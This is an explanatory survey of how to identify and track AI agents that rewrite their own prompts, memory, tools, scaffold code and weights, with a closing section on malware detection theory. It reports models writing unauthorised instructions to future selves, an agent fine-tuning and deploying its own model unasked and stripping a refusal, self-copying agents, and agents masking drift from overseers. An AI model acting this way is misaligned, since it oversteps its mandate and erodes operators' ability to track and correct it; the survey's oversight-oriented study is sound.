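# Identifying and tracking AI agents that change their own code and prompts

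## What it means to identify an agent that changes

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so the model can take actions, such as running a command or editing a file, as well as produce text. Identifying an agent means either linking something observed, such as a login or a deleted database, to the agent that caused it, or checking that the agent now running is the one somebody approved earlier. Engineers can often identify ordinary software by comparing it with a known copy, but this is unreliable for agents because an agent with the right access can rewrite its own instructions, tools and code while it runs.

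### A small coding agent

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is a neural network, in practice a very large file of numbers called weights, that takes in text and produces text. The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, is everything around the model: the control loop, the prompts, the tools and the memory. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The documentation of Anthropic's coding agent likewise describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it, a description that *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) repeats. Some writers use "scaffold" only for what exists before a run starts and "harness" for what executes the run. But this distinction fails in practice because, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent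 Harness* (2026) points out, programs reassemble or extend the scaffold's contents at runtime.

One of the smallest working examples of an agent is mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of Python that fix bugs in other people's code. Its developers describe it on the *Nano SWE Agent* page of PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The program starts a list of messages with a prompt (its standing instructions) and a description of the bug, then sends the list to a model. The model replies with a command for bash, the standard Linux command line. The program runs the command, appends the result to the list and sends the whole list back. This repeats until the model submits a fix or the run reaches a limit, by default 250 steps or three dollars. Bash is the program's only tool, and the message list is its only memory. The list also serves as the trajectory, the ordered record of the run.

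The model keeps no state between calls, so the program has to resend everything each time. Whatever distinguishes this agent from all the others that use the same model is therefore text and code on a disk, which bash can edit.

Suppose a software company runs such an agent on its own server. The company rents the model from a provider over the internet and has added a file of notes that the agent reads at the start of each run. Three things then happen.

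An agent adds a line to its own prompt file, telling it to run every test before submitting. The program loaded the old prompt when the run began, so the new line won't take effect until the program restarts.

In the middle of a later run, the agent writes a small script for editing files and uses it instead of the standard commands. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) added this ability to mini-SWE-agent in *Live-SWE-agent*. After every step, the model gets a short prompt to consider whether a new tool would help. Among other things, it wrote an editor that warns when the text to be replaced is missing, and a reader for a library-catalogue format involved in one bug. With the same model, the share of bugs fixed on a standard benchmark rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, which gives developers a clear reason to let agents write their own tools.

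Finally, the agent copies its folder, with the prompt, scripts and notes, to a second machine and starts a process there. Whether an agent can do any of this depends on the set-up. Users of Mini-SWE-agent can confine its commands to a sealed-off container and keep the loop and the prompt file outside it, where the commands can't reach them.

### Four meanings of "which agent is this?"

Someone who asks which agent this is may want to identify the model that produces the text, the running instance (one process on one machine), the lineage (the chain of versions and copies that leads back to an original), or the person or organisation accountable for what happened. For the company's agent, the answers differ after each change.

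| Change | Model | Running instance | Lineage | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits its prompt | Same | New process at the next start | Same line, new version | The company |
| Adds a tool | Same | Same process throughout | Same line, new version | The company |
| Copies itself to a second machine | Same, if the copy calls the same service | Two processes at once | One line, two branches | The company, or whoever controls the second machine |

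The copy is harder to identify. The folder contains what the agent needs to call a model but not the model itself, so both processes call the same provider with the company's access key. If the copy obtains a different key, the provider sees a different customer. If the second machine runs a freely downloadable model instead, the two processes also use different models and share only their lineage.

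*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) draws a similar fourfold division: the model, the configured agent, the running workload and the authority that a person has delegated. It omits lineage, which matters here because a typical identifier for the configured agent is a hash of its system prompt. By that measure, adding one line produces a new agent, though nobody at the company would describe it that way. The paper also notes that a single configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous instances. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports from a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force that internet standards engineers have not always separated the identity of a piece of software from that of one running instance.

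*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) approaches the problem from a legal perspective. It distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an action to a human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law could sanction the unit itself. Thick identity does not always match lineage. Seventeen copies that pursue one goal might count as a single agent, while two branches of one lineage that have drifted toward different goals would count as two. Thick identity is also much harder to establish than lineage because, as Arbel and colleagues concede, two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. Lineage is a historical fact that a good enough log can establish. Using lineage also removes the paper's puzzle about which of two copies is the original, since both descend from the same ancestor and there is no need to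 choose between them.

### What "the same" can mean

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, offer a formal definition. They describe an agent by a set of attributes, measure how far each attribute moves over time, and define the agent's identity as the attributes that stay put:

$$\text{identity} = \Big\{\, k \;:\; \max_{s,\,u \,\in\, W} \operatorname{dist}\big(x_k(s),\, x_k(u)\big) \le \epsilon \,\Big\}$$

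Here $x_k(s)$ is the value of attribute $k$ at time $s$, $\operatorname{dist}$ measures how far apart two values are, $W$ is the stretch of time considered, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed between any two moments in $W$. An attribute that meets this condition is an invariant. For the company's agent, the wording of the prompt is an invariant over one afternoon but not over a month. The right choice of $W$ and $\epsilon$ depends on what the identification is for.

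A property that stays the same as an agent changes can still fail to distinguish it from other agents. The model stays the same through all three changes, but the provider's other customers use that model too. A constant model also does not guarantee constant behaviour. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes how an update to the harness alone can change an agent's tools, its context and when it stops. Drift can also occur without any edit. When Perrier and Bennett had simulated agents describe themselves repeatedly over a series of interactions, the descriptions moved steadily away from the starting description.

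### Fingerprints, watermarks, identifiers and attestation

A fingerprint is a naturally occurring pattern by which an observer can recognise a model or an agent. For example, one model may habitually reread a file after editing it, while another replies straight away. A watermark is a pattern that somebody deliberately puts into outputs or actions to detect it later. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction. Someone with control over the agent must insert a watermark beforehand, whereas fingerprinting requires only reference samples. Collecting labelled samples of a known model or agent for later comparison is called enrolment.

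An identifier is a label that somebody assigns to an agent or computes from it. For example, PyPI lists a hash, a short string computed from a file's exact contents, for each release file of mini-SWE-agent. If one character of the file changes, the hash no longer matches. A hash of this kind is a commitment because it makes any later change to the content detectable. A name or a secret key stays the same when the agent is edited, so it carries no information about what the agent has become. Copying the agent's folder also copies any name or key stored in it.

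Attestation is signed evidence of which software or configuration a machine is running. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard description. The machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier compares the evidence with reference values, and a third party, such as a bank's server, uses the result to decide whether to interact with the machine. On a typical computer, the evidence builds up in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program measures the operating system before handing over control. Every measurement therefore describes a component as it was just before it started. An attestation of the company's server at launch would cover the original prompt only if someone had included it among the measured files. It would not cover the editing script that the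 agent wrote an hour later, or the model, which runs on the provider's hardware.

Attribution links an observed action to a model, an agent, a deployment or a responsible party. Investigators of computer intrusions had to make similar distinctions long before AI agents existed. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin imagines an attack on a US defence computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from Karen's home computer in Arkansas, which George controls from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen in a Russian crime group, and the head of that group recently heard a friend in Russian intelligence complain about the San Francisco facility. Attribution can mean identifying the machine, the person controlling it or the party ultimately responsible, and Lin argues that all three involve some uncertainty. With an agent, there may be no person controlling the machine when the damage happens.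 Investigators then have to trace the action from the machine to whoever launched the agent, possibly several versions and copies earlier.

### Measuring how often recognition fails

Fingerprinting studies report results for two tasks. In closed-set identification, the true source is always one of the enrolled candidates, and the method only has to pick which one. In open-set identification, the source may be none of them, so the method must also be able to return "unknown". Identifying an unfamiliar agent on the open internet is an open-set task.

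Wang and colleagues use three measures for it. Known correct acceptance is the share of samples from enrolled models that the method both accepts and names correctly. The false acceptance rate is the share of samples from unknown models that it wrongly matches to an enrolled one. Balanced accuracy averages the successes on the two groups:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{known correct acceptance} + (1 - \text{false acceptance rate})}{2}$$

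In one test, the method correctly named the model behind 75.83% of samples from enrolled models and wrongly attributed 15% of samples from unknown models to enrolled ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 80%. The test was hard because the unknown models were siblings of enrolled ones. Even with 80% balanced accuracy, most of the names an investigator got would be wrong if few samples came from enrolled models. If only 50 of 1,000 samples did, the method would, at the same rates, correctly name about 38 of them and wrongly attribute about 140 of the other 950 to enrolled models.

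A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances, but it also reduces correct ones. When Wang and colleagues divided their calibration data differently, false acceptances fell to 2.5% and correct acceptances to 58.75%. Balanced accuracy barely changed, at 78.1%, so it is not enough on its own to tell which kind of mistake a method makes.

### Cooperative and uncooperative settings

How an agent can be identified depends largely on whether its operator, the person or organisation running it, wants others to recognise it. If the operator does, the agent can carry credentials that someone keeps up to date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a system in which agents would have unique, verifiable identifiers, with credentials that expire and that the agent cannot pass on. Developers would announce material changes to a model, and deployers would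 attest to the agent again whenever it or its model changed. Public registers of agents also rely on operators who want their agents to be recognised.

Operators who are willing to identify their agents still have reasons to withhold some information. Flanagan gives the example of a person whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the agent uses the same identifier with every service, those services could link their records and infer both the medical condition and the job search.

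In the uncooperative setting, the operator is absent or hostile. An operator can be absent without bad intent. The company might shut down its own server and forget the second machine, where the copy keeps working with nobody to renew its credentials or answer questions about it. A hostile operator deliberately makes its agents hard to trace, and Arbel and colleagues expect this to be common, through impersonation or large numbers of short-lived agents. In their invented case of a home network that breaks into neighbouring networks, a "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" appears in the logs but nobody claims it, and some of the other agents involved no longer exist. They add that even careful users, knowing they might be liable, will prefer agents that are hard to trace.

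One agent can also depend on several parties, only some of whom may have something to hide. Wang and colleagues designed their method for cases where a developer runs an agent openly but the remote service secretly swaps in a different model from the one it advertises.

Identifying an agent that changes therefore depends mainly on which of its properties persist and who can observe them. The weights behind the company's agent survive all three changes, but only the model provider can inspect them. The company can read the prompt, the scripts and the notes, but the agent can rewrite all of these. A website that the second copy visits receives its requests and any credentials it presents. An investigator who arrives weeks later has whatever logs survive, and Lin warns that an internet provider may soon delete its record of which customer had which address. The account that pays for the model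 calls could outlast all of this, but an outsider would need the model provider's help to learn who owns it.

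## Which parts of a running agent change

The company's bug-fixing agent can rewrite the text and code in its own folder, but not its model, which runs on the provider's hardware. When an operator runs the model on its own hardware, an agent can sometimes change the weights too. The five parts that can change are therefore the prompt, the memory, the skills and tools, the scaffold's code, and the weights.

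Much of what an agent writes doesn't change the agent. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts an update as a change to the agent only if the agent keeps it as one of its components and uses it in later work. A bug fix for a customer is therefore output, while an editing script that the agent wrote at step 40 and still uses at step 90 is a change to the agent.

### Prompts and self-descriptions

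A single bash command can change a prompt file. Some agents also load a file that describes their character and role, a layer *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) calls self-narrative. An agent could edit these files at every step, even if the edits take effect only at the next start. The operator can compare two versions line by line and restore the old one. The model provider could also notice the change, because the scaffold sends the whole prompt with each call, but a website the agent visits has no access to either version.

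The length of an edit is a poor predictor of its effect. In one test, Tallam replaced a two-sentence self-description that acknowledged uncertainty with one that called for directness and few caveats. The average answer from GPT-4o mini shrank from 1,580 characters to 508. Claude Haiku 4.5's average fell only from 1,726 to 1,530 after the same edit.

### Memory

The message list, an agent's short-term memory, grows at every step. When it gets too long for the model to take in, many scaffolds have the model write a summary and continue from that. The summary can then affect what the agent does for the rest of the run. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that some models in training had put unauthorised instructions into such summaries.

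Long-term memory consists of notes that survive from one run to the next. How often it changes depends heavily on the scaffold. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) gave coding agents memory tools that worked and mentioned them 32 times in the instruction files, yet the agents wrote to memory at most once in any of five runs. In another run, the agent made no memory calls in 114 turns, even though the store already held four relevant notes. When the scaffold inserted notes into an agent's context, the agent looked one up, deleted one that its work had made obsolete and added a new one. A scaffold that saves something after every session will therefore change the memory much faster than one that leaves the decision to the model.

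An operator can read every note and still not know how strongly each one will affect later decisions. An operator who knows which note to delete can do so easily, but by then that note may have influenced other notes the agent wrote or edits it made to its prompt.

### Restoring the prompt but keeping the memory

Tallam tested what happens when an operator restores an agent's original prompt after an edit but leaves its memory alone. The original self-description instructed the agent to be careful, ask clarifying questions and admit what it didn't know. The edited one instructed it to be decisive and keep caveats to a minimum. To build up the agent's memory, Tallam sent it repeated messages from a user whose team hated long analysis and rewarded speed, and the scaffold selected which exchanges to store.

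The agent then used GPT-4.1 mini to answer five ambiguous workplace questions, such as whether to roll out an urgent security patch that might break a large customer's system. GPT-4.1 gave each answer a trait score from 1 to 7 for how strongly it showed the decisive, low-caveat style. It also scored how well each answer matched the agent's current self-description.

| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Trait score | Match with self-description |
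|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Built up under the edit | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit and the memory together raised the trait score by 5 points. After the restoration, the score was still 3.4 points above the control, so 0.68 of the shift (3.4/5) remained. The paper calls this fraction the hysteresis ratio.

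This small test used five tasks and one family of models, and the judge came from that family too. The judge was also shown which self-description was active, so the scoring wasn't blind. Both edited conditions reached the top of the scale, so the true shift could be larger than five points and the surviving share smaller than 0.68.

A more serious problem is that Tallam never gave the stored messages to an agent that had always had the original description. Those messages asked for speed and few caveats, so an agent that stays brisk after the restoration may simply be following its user's recorded wishes. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the prompt edit had a lasting effect or whether the messages alone would have produced a score of 5.4. The experiment does support the weaker claim that restoring a prompt may not restore behaviour while the memory remains. That is still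 a problem for identification, because a hash of the restored prompt would match the one taken at launch even though the agent would answer differently.

Tallam ran a second test without the judge or the suggestive messages, collecting 240 answers from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, with a memory of 50 generic technical questions and answers. Tallam used embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning) to measure the distance between each answer and the control answer. After the restoration, 78% of the shift remained for GPT-4o mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

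These figures are weaker evidence than the first result, although they look stronger. With GPT-4o mini, the restored agent was 0.149 from the control and an agent with the edited prompt and no memory was 0.153 from it, so three different set-ups were all about equally far from the control. As the paper acknowledges, any change to the model's context might move its answers about this far, and no condition both restored the prompt and cleared the memory. The control's distance is zero only because the test compared each control answer with itself. Two runs of an unchanged agent could differ somewhat, and the test didn't measure by how much.

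### Skills and tools

Besides tools, an agent may have skills. Each skill is a file of instructions for one kind of job, commonly named SKILL.md. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), a study of how revisions to skill files affect coding agents, includes runs in which the agent decides whether to open the file. A revised skill can therefore go unused until the agent gets a relevant task, and an observer who tests the agent only on other tasks will not notice the revision.

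Agents differ widely in when they make tools. Live-SWE-agent, the modified version of mini-SWE-agent, considers whether to make a new tool after every step. The networking company ngrok built a coding agent called bmo, whose prompt told it to build a tool immediately whenever it met friction. But bmo built almost none during active work and instead built them during scheduled maintenance passes. A list of bmo's tools made just after a pass would therefore stay nearly accurate until the next one, while a list of Live-SWE-agent's tools could be out of date within minutes.

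The operator can see new tools by listing the agent's files and can remove a tool by deleting it, but deleting it doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it.

### Scaffold code

A change to the scaffold's code applies on every run, whereas a line in a prompt works only if the model follows it. Code changes can be small. lispmeister's *First Light* (2026) describes a personal project in which an agent's first change to its own code added line numbers to the output of its file-reading tool. A separate supervisor program copied the code into a container, kept the versions on branches with tags and enforced time limits, but made no decisions about the edit. Anyone who can read the repository can therefore see what changed, and going back to an earlier tag undoes it.

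*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) took the idea further with a system called SICA, in which the same agent fixes bugs and rewrites all of its own Python code. According to tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026), SICA began with a file editor that overwrote entire files, and soon replaced it with one that writes only the changes. By the ninth round it had added a tool for finding functions and variables in a large codebase. An experienced programmer would make these improvements too, but they also change the working habits by which an observer might recognise the agent.

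### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The best-known system built to rewrite its own scaffold is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI introduced in 2025. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real coding agents, so the Darwin version tests each rewrite instead. It works as follows:

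1. An archive starts with one simple coding agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only bash and a file-editing tool.
2. The program picks an agent from the archive to be the parent.
3. The parent's code and the record of a task it failed go to the model, which proposes a change and writes it into a copy of the code.
4. The new version attempts a set of coding tasks, and the program records its score.
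5. If the new version does well enough, it joins the archive. Older versions stay there, so the next round can branch from any of them.

Over many rounds the archive grows into a family tree. The changes included better management of the model's context and having one part of the agent review another's work. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a reported increase from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a different subset. Some of the gain may be luck, because keeping the highest scorers also keeps some that scored well by chance. To guard against this, a later system, AIDE², accepts a rewrite only after a hidden test.

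In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model never changes. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) lists the agent's code and the archive of versions as the part of the system that can change, and places the model, the code repositories and the test feedback outside that part. *Recursivism* (2026) adds that the goal, a high benchmark score, also stays fixed. The rewriting takes place in test rounds, before anyone deploys the result. The archive can show which version came from which, but a copy of the winning agent on a server carries no such record unless its operator attaches one.

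Later systems changed how the search works:

- **Huxley-Gödel Machine.** This system picks parents by how well their descendants have done, so an agent with a mediocre score can be a good choice if its branch of the tree is productive.
- **Hyperagents.** In the Darwin Gödel Machine, part of the procedure for making improvements was fixed. As AlphaSignal's *When AI agents learn to engineer themselves* explains, researchers at Meta merged the agent that does the task and the agent that does the editing into one program. *Hyperagents* presents this as a way for a system to improve how it improves.
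- **Mendel Gödel Machine.** Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, revise an agent using its records from several tasks at once, or using the record of an agent from another lineage that attempted the same task.
- **SIA-W.** *SIA-W* first improves the scaffold and then, once that has matured, trains the model's weights on feedback from the task. On a legal classification benchmark, the combination scored 16 percentage points higher than scaffold changes alone.

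In the Mendel Gödel Machine, a new version inherits its code from one parent but can include a change learned from an agent on a different branch. A record of parents alone would miss that influence. Two branches could also come to resemble each other this way, so a comparison of their code might suggest a common ancestor they don't have.

### Weights

An agent that uses a model hosted by a provider can't change the model's weights, although a one-line edit to the agent's configuration might make it call a different model. If the weights are stored on its operator's own machines, the agent can train the model further, edit the weights directly or replace the model file.

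*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, reports an experiment in which a coding agent replaced its own model without being told to. The agent and the application it had to maintain ran on separate instances of one openly downloadable model, both loaded from the same file. The application was meant to translate plain-language requests into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented, but it got 0% of the test queries right.

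The agent was told that users were getting wrong outputs and asked to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, the evaluation and training tools, and the weights, and it could deploy a new model. It concluded that the shared model was at fault, fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples) and deployed the result. From then on, the application and any new instance of the coding agent would run on the changed model.

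Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to the training tools and weights, and less often when there was a clear fix in the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when neither the task nor the repository hinted at it, but Irregular found them less reliable at completing the whole update.

The training had side effects. Irregular showed that an updated model could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, the agent's training removed a refusal that the model had learned earlier. Because the two roles shared one file, each change reached every service and agent that used that file.

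The set-up made this outcome easier than it would be in most companies. The agent had access to everything it needed, and extra training can teach a model an invented language, whereas an ordinary bug can usually be fixed with less effort in the code. The experiment therefore shows that a routine maintenance request can lead to a new model, but not how often this happens in practice. Unlike the company's agent, whose folder changes while its model stays the same, the next instance here could run on a new model while its prompt, tools and scaffold all still matched their old hashes.

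By November 2026, models could also change their weights without training. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to practice math problems, a Python session that could read and overwrite its weights, and a limited number of test runs. The session blocked every training method. The model looked for the cause of its failures, wrote an edit and compared the edited version with the original on the same problems. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, on 490 problems it had not seen. In five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems, it withdrew its edit. Smaller models from the same family either made no edit or broke themselves.

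The model that does the editing keeps its old weights until the session ends, much as the company's agent keeps its old prompt until a restart. Each of those sessions also began from the published weights, so the edits didn't build on one another. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), however, an edit that helps on held-out problems becomes part of the model, and the edited model writes the next one. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to an agent that does household tasks in a text simulation and edits its weights between tasks. Over four sessions, the agent kept one edit, which changed a single block of weights, took 7.7 hours on one graphics processor and raised the share of tasks completed from 41.6% to 45.2%.

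Changes to weights are slower and rarer than changes to prompts. They are also hard to detect from outside, and a difference of 3.6 points in completed tasks took thousands of episodes to measure. Detecting changes is much easier with the original file, since a hash reveals that something changed and a direct comparison shows where. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, quotes a case in which GPT-6 Astra repaired a small model by editing 0.016% of its weights. The other 99.984% would still match the original, which is strong evidence of where the file came from.

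Working out what a change does is harder. *Bench the Weights* (2026) tested whether 19 leading models, working as coding agents, could find and reverse faults planted in neural networks. No model released before September 2026 solved more than one problem, but models released in November did much better.

An operator who kept a copy of the old weights can restore them exactly. Without a copy, the operator may at best get a working substitute. When Fan and colleagues overwrote part of a copy of their 27-billion-weight model with noise, the undamaged model repaired the copy using values of its own. The repaired copy regained 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks, but its hash would not match the original's.

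Operators can also require a person to approve an edit before it is used. In *Weight Coding* (2026), an agent tried more than 2,000 configurations of edits to a commercial recommendation model, and engineers chose which ones to deploy. The agent was editing another model, but the same approval step would work for edits to an agent's own weights.

### Comparing the layers

Tallam offers a rough way to compare these changes. The framework has five layers: pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities; post-training alignment, which shapes its defaults and refusals; self-narrative; memory; and changes to the weights during use. Each layer gets four values between 0 and 1, namely how fast it changes (μ), how easily people can observe it (o), how easily they can reverse a change (r) and how strongly it affects what happens downstream (c). The governance load of a layer, meaning how hard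 it is to keep under control, is

$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1 - r)}{o + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε, here 0.05, stops the result from exploding when a layer is almost invisible.

| Layer, highest load first | Load (g) | Speed of change (μ) | Downstream effect (c) | Reversibility (r) | Observability (o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights changed in use | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Memory | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
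| Post-training alignment | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Pretraining | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Self-narrative | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The self-narrative changes fastest but has the lowest load, because anyone with access can read it and restore an earlier version. Weights change far less often but have the highest load, because their values for observability and reversibility are low.

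The numbers are Tallam's illustrations, not measurements, and the ranking is sensitive to them. If an operator saves a copy of the weights before every edit, raising reversibility from 0.10 to 0.95, the load falls from 0.90 to 0.05. Saving the memory after every write, with the same reversibility, would cut its load from 0.61 to about 0.05. The 0.95 may be too high, because backups can't undo what an agent did between the edit and the rollback, but the formula suggests that much of the difficulty comes from poor record-keeping.

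The framework also has no layer for tools or scaffold code. It treats the scaffold as part of the rule that turns one state of the agent into the next. That works for an agent with a fixed scaffold, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine the rule itself changes, and none of the five layers would register the change.

More useful for identification is the distinction between actual and observable drift. If $z_\ell(t)$ is the state of layer $\ell$ at time $t$, and $O(x_t)$ is the part of the whole agent $x_t$ that an overseer can see, then

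$$D = \sum_{\ell=1}^{5} \alpha_\ell\, d_\ell\big(z_\ell(t_0),\, z_\ell(t_1)\big), \qquad D_{\text{obs}} = d_O\big(O(x_{t_0}),\, O(x_{t_1})\big)$$

Each $d$ measures distance, and $\alpha_\ell$ weights a layer by how much a change in it matters for safety. There is no agreed way to set these weightings or to put an altered memory and an altered model on one scale, so $D$ is more a way of stating the problem than something an operator could calculate. In Irregular's experiment the model changed, but an overseer who checked only prompts and scaffold code would have recorded $D_{\text{obs}} = 0$ if those files stayed the same. Tallam warns that the gap between $D$ and $D_{\text{obs}}$ may widen once people rely on a visible layer as a sign of stability, because an agent can then keep that layer steady while its behaviour shifts through the others.

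The table below assumes that each change happens alone. None of these changes alters the agent's ancestry, and none replaces its name or secret keys unless the agent edits those too.

| Change | What it leaves intact | What may no longer match a record from launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or self-description | Weights, scaffold code, tools, stored memory | Hash of the prompt; length and style of answers |
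| Memory | Weights, scaffold code, tools, prompt file | Contents of the memory; decisions that draw on it |
| Skill or tool | Weights, control loop, stored memory | List of tools and skills; behaviour on tasks that use them |
| Scaffold code | Weights; the prompt and memory files, if the new code still reads them | Hash of the code; order of actions, use of context and stopping point |
| Small edit to the weights | Nearly all the weights; every file in the scaffold | Hash of the weights; behaviour, sometimes only slightly |
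| Further training of the model | Model architecture, as a rule; every file in the scaffold | Hash of the weights; knowledge, refusals and style |
| Replacement with a different model | Every file in the scaffold except the model setting | Everything that depends on the model |

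## How malware research recognises code that rewrites itself

Antivirus researchers have faced a similar problem since the 1980s, because some viruses change their own code every time they spread. They have proved that no program can recognise such code perfectly, but they have also developed several methods that recognise it well enough to be useful. Most of these methods rely on something that stays the same when the code changes, so their value for AI agents depends on whether it also stays the same when agents change.

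### Byte signatures and how viruses avoid them

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. The traditional way to find one is to look for a byte signature, a short sequence of bytes that occurs in every copy of the virus and almost never in legitimate software. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) gives a simple example in which a virus leaves 1234567 as the first line of every infected program, and a modified "run" command refuses to start any program that begins with that line. An attacker who learns of the check can change the line to 123456 and get past it.

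Searching for signatures is fast. In *Reliable identification of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete* (2003), Spinellis notes that a standard algorithm finds a pattern of M bytes in a program of N bytes in at most N + M steps. But a signature has to be long enough to be distinctive. In Spinellis's example, an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files probably contains any given four-byte pattern. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns, so each would appear about four times by chance.

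Polymorphic viruses avoid signature detection by encrypting their main code with a different key in each copy and varying the short routine that decrypts it. The virus still has to decrypt its main code before running it, so defenders can capture the code at that point. *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* (Selçuk, Orhan and Batur) describes a tool called PolyUnpack that lists every sequence of instructions in a file, runs the program one instruction at a time and reports any sequence not on the list. Analysts can then examine the decrypted code.

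Metamorphic code is harder to catch because the program rewrites its whole body in each copy. It may replace instructions with equivalent ones, reorder those that don't depend on each other, or add some that do nothing. *A Survey of Stealth Malware Attacks* (Rudd, Rozsa and colleagues, 2016) explains that this kind of mutation changes how the code looks but not what it does. As a result, there may be no constant code to search for, even in memory.

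### Cohen's contradiction

Cohen showed in 1984 that no detector can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. The argument is also part of the theory in the journal article *Computer Viruses* (1987). Suppose a detector D could do this. An attacker could then write a program that runs D on its own code. If D returns "virus", the program does nothing harmful. If D returns "not a virus", the program infects another file. Both results are wrong, so D can't exist.

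A second argument by Cohen bears more directly on identity. It shows that no procedure can always tell from the code alone whether two versions of a program are equivalent, meaning that they do the same thing. Suppose a procedure D could. A virus could then produce two versions that differ in one line, each of which runs D on the pair. If D returns "equivalent", one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they are not equivalent. If D returns "different", neither prints anything, so they behave identically. D is wrong in both cases. Both versions spread regardless of what they print, so even two versions of one virus need not be fully equivalent.

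In 1991, Franz Steinparz pointed out a small flaw in the first argument, as Selçuk and colleagues mention. If D is itself a virus, a program that runs D may count as infected, and "virus" would be the right answer. Cohen's later proof instead showed that a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Turing had proved that no algorithm can answer that question in every case.

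The proofs rule out a detector that is right about every program, but a detector that sometimes makes mistakes is still possible. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses in return for catching many viruses. A detector can also answer a narrower question, such as whether a program infects anything during its first million steps on a particular machine, by running the program for that long in a sealed-off copy of the machine. The test doesn't cover anything the program does later, however, and some malware waits for a particular date or command.

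### A virus with no perfect detector

Cohen's first result doesn't rule out a perfect detector for each virus, and in 1984 Cohen wrote that a suitable scheme could detect any particular virus. Chess and White (2000) showed in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* that at least one virus has no error-free detector.

"An Undetectable Computer Virus" defines a virus as a family of programs in which every member eventually produces every other. A virus that copies itself exactly is a family of one. The paper constructs a virus, W, with a subroutine that can differ from copy to copy. When W runs, it applies the subroutine to its own code. If the subroutine returns "true", W stops. Otherwise, W makes a new copy with a randomly generated program as the subroutine.

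For any proposed detector for W, one possible copy contains the detector itself, since the subroutine can be any program. If the detector returns "true" for that copy, the copy stops without spreading, so it isn't a virus and the detector has raised a false alarm. If the detector returns anything else, the copy spreads and the detector has missed a virus.

The two results differ in the order of "every" and "some":

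$$\text{Cohen: } \forall D\;\exists V\;(D \text{ fails on } V) \qquad\qquad \text{Chess and White: } \exists V\;\forall D\;(D \text{ fails on } V)$$

In Cohen's proof, every detector fails on some virus, perhaps a different one for each detector. In Chess and White's proof, a single virus, W, defeats every detector, even when analysts have a copy and understand it completely. W still defeats a detector that is allowed to confuse it with other viruses, because a copy that stops when the detector flags it isn't infected with any virus, so flagging it is still an error.

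In practice W would be easy to deal with. Chess and White concede that it isn't a very viable virus, and a scanner could flag every program with W's overall structure, whatever the subroutine. The only false alarms would be for programs that closely resemble a virus but don't spread, and no user would object to those. Chess and White propose a more useful standard, under which a scanner should find every viable copy and raise false alarms for very few of the innocent programs that actually exist on people's computers.

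### Why a length limit doesn't make it easy

Real viruses have limited length, so a known mutating virus has a finite number of possible copies, and a detector could in principle check them all. But Spinellis proved that reliably identifying such a virus is NP-complete, and no known method solves every large instance of an NP-complete problem quickly.

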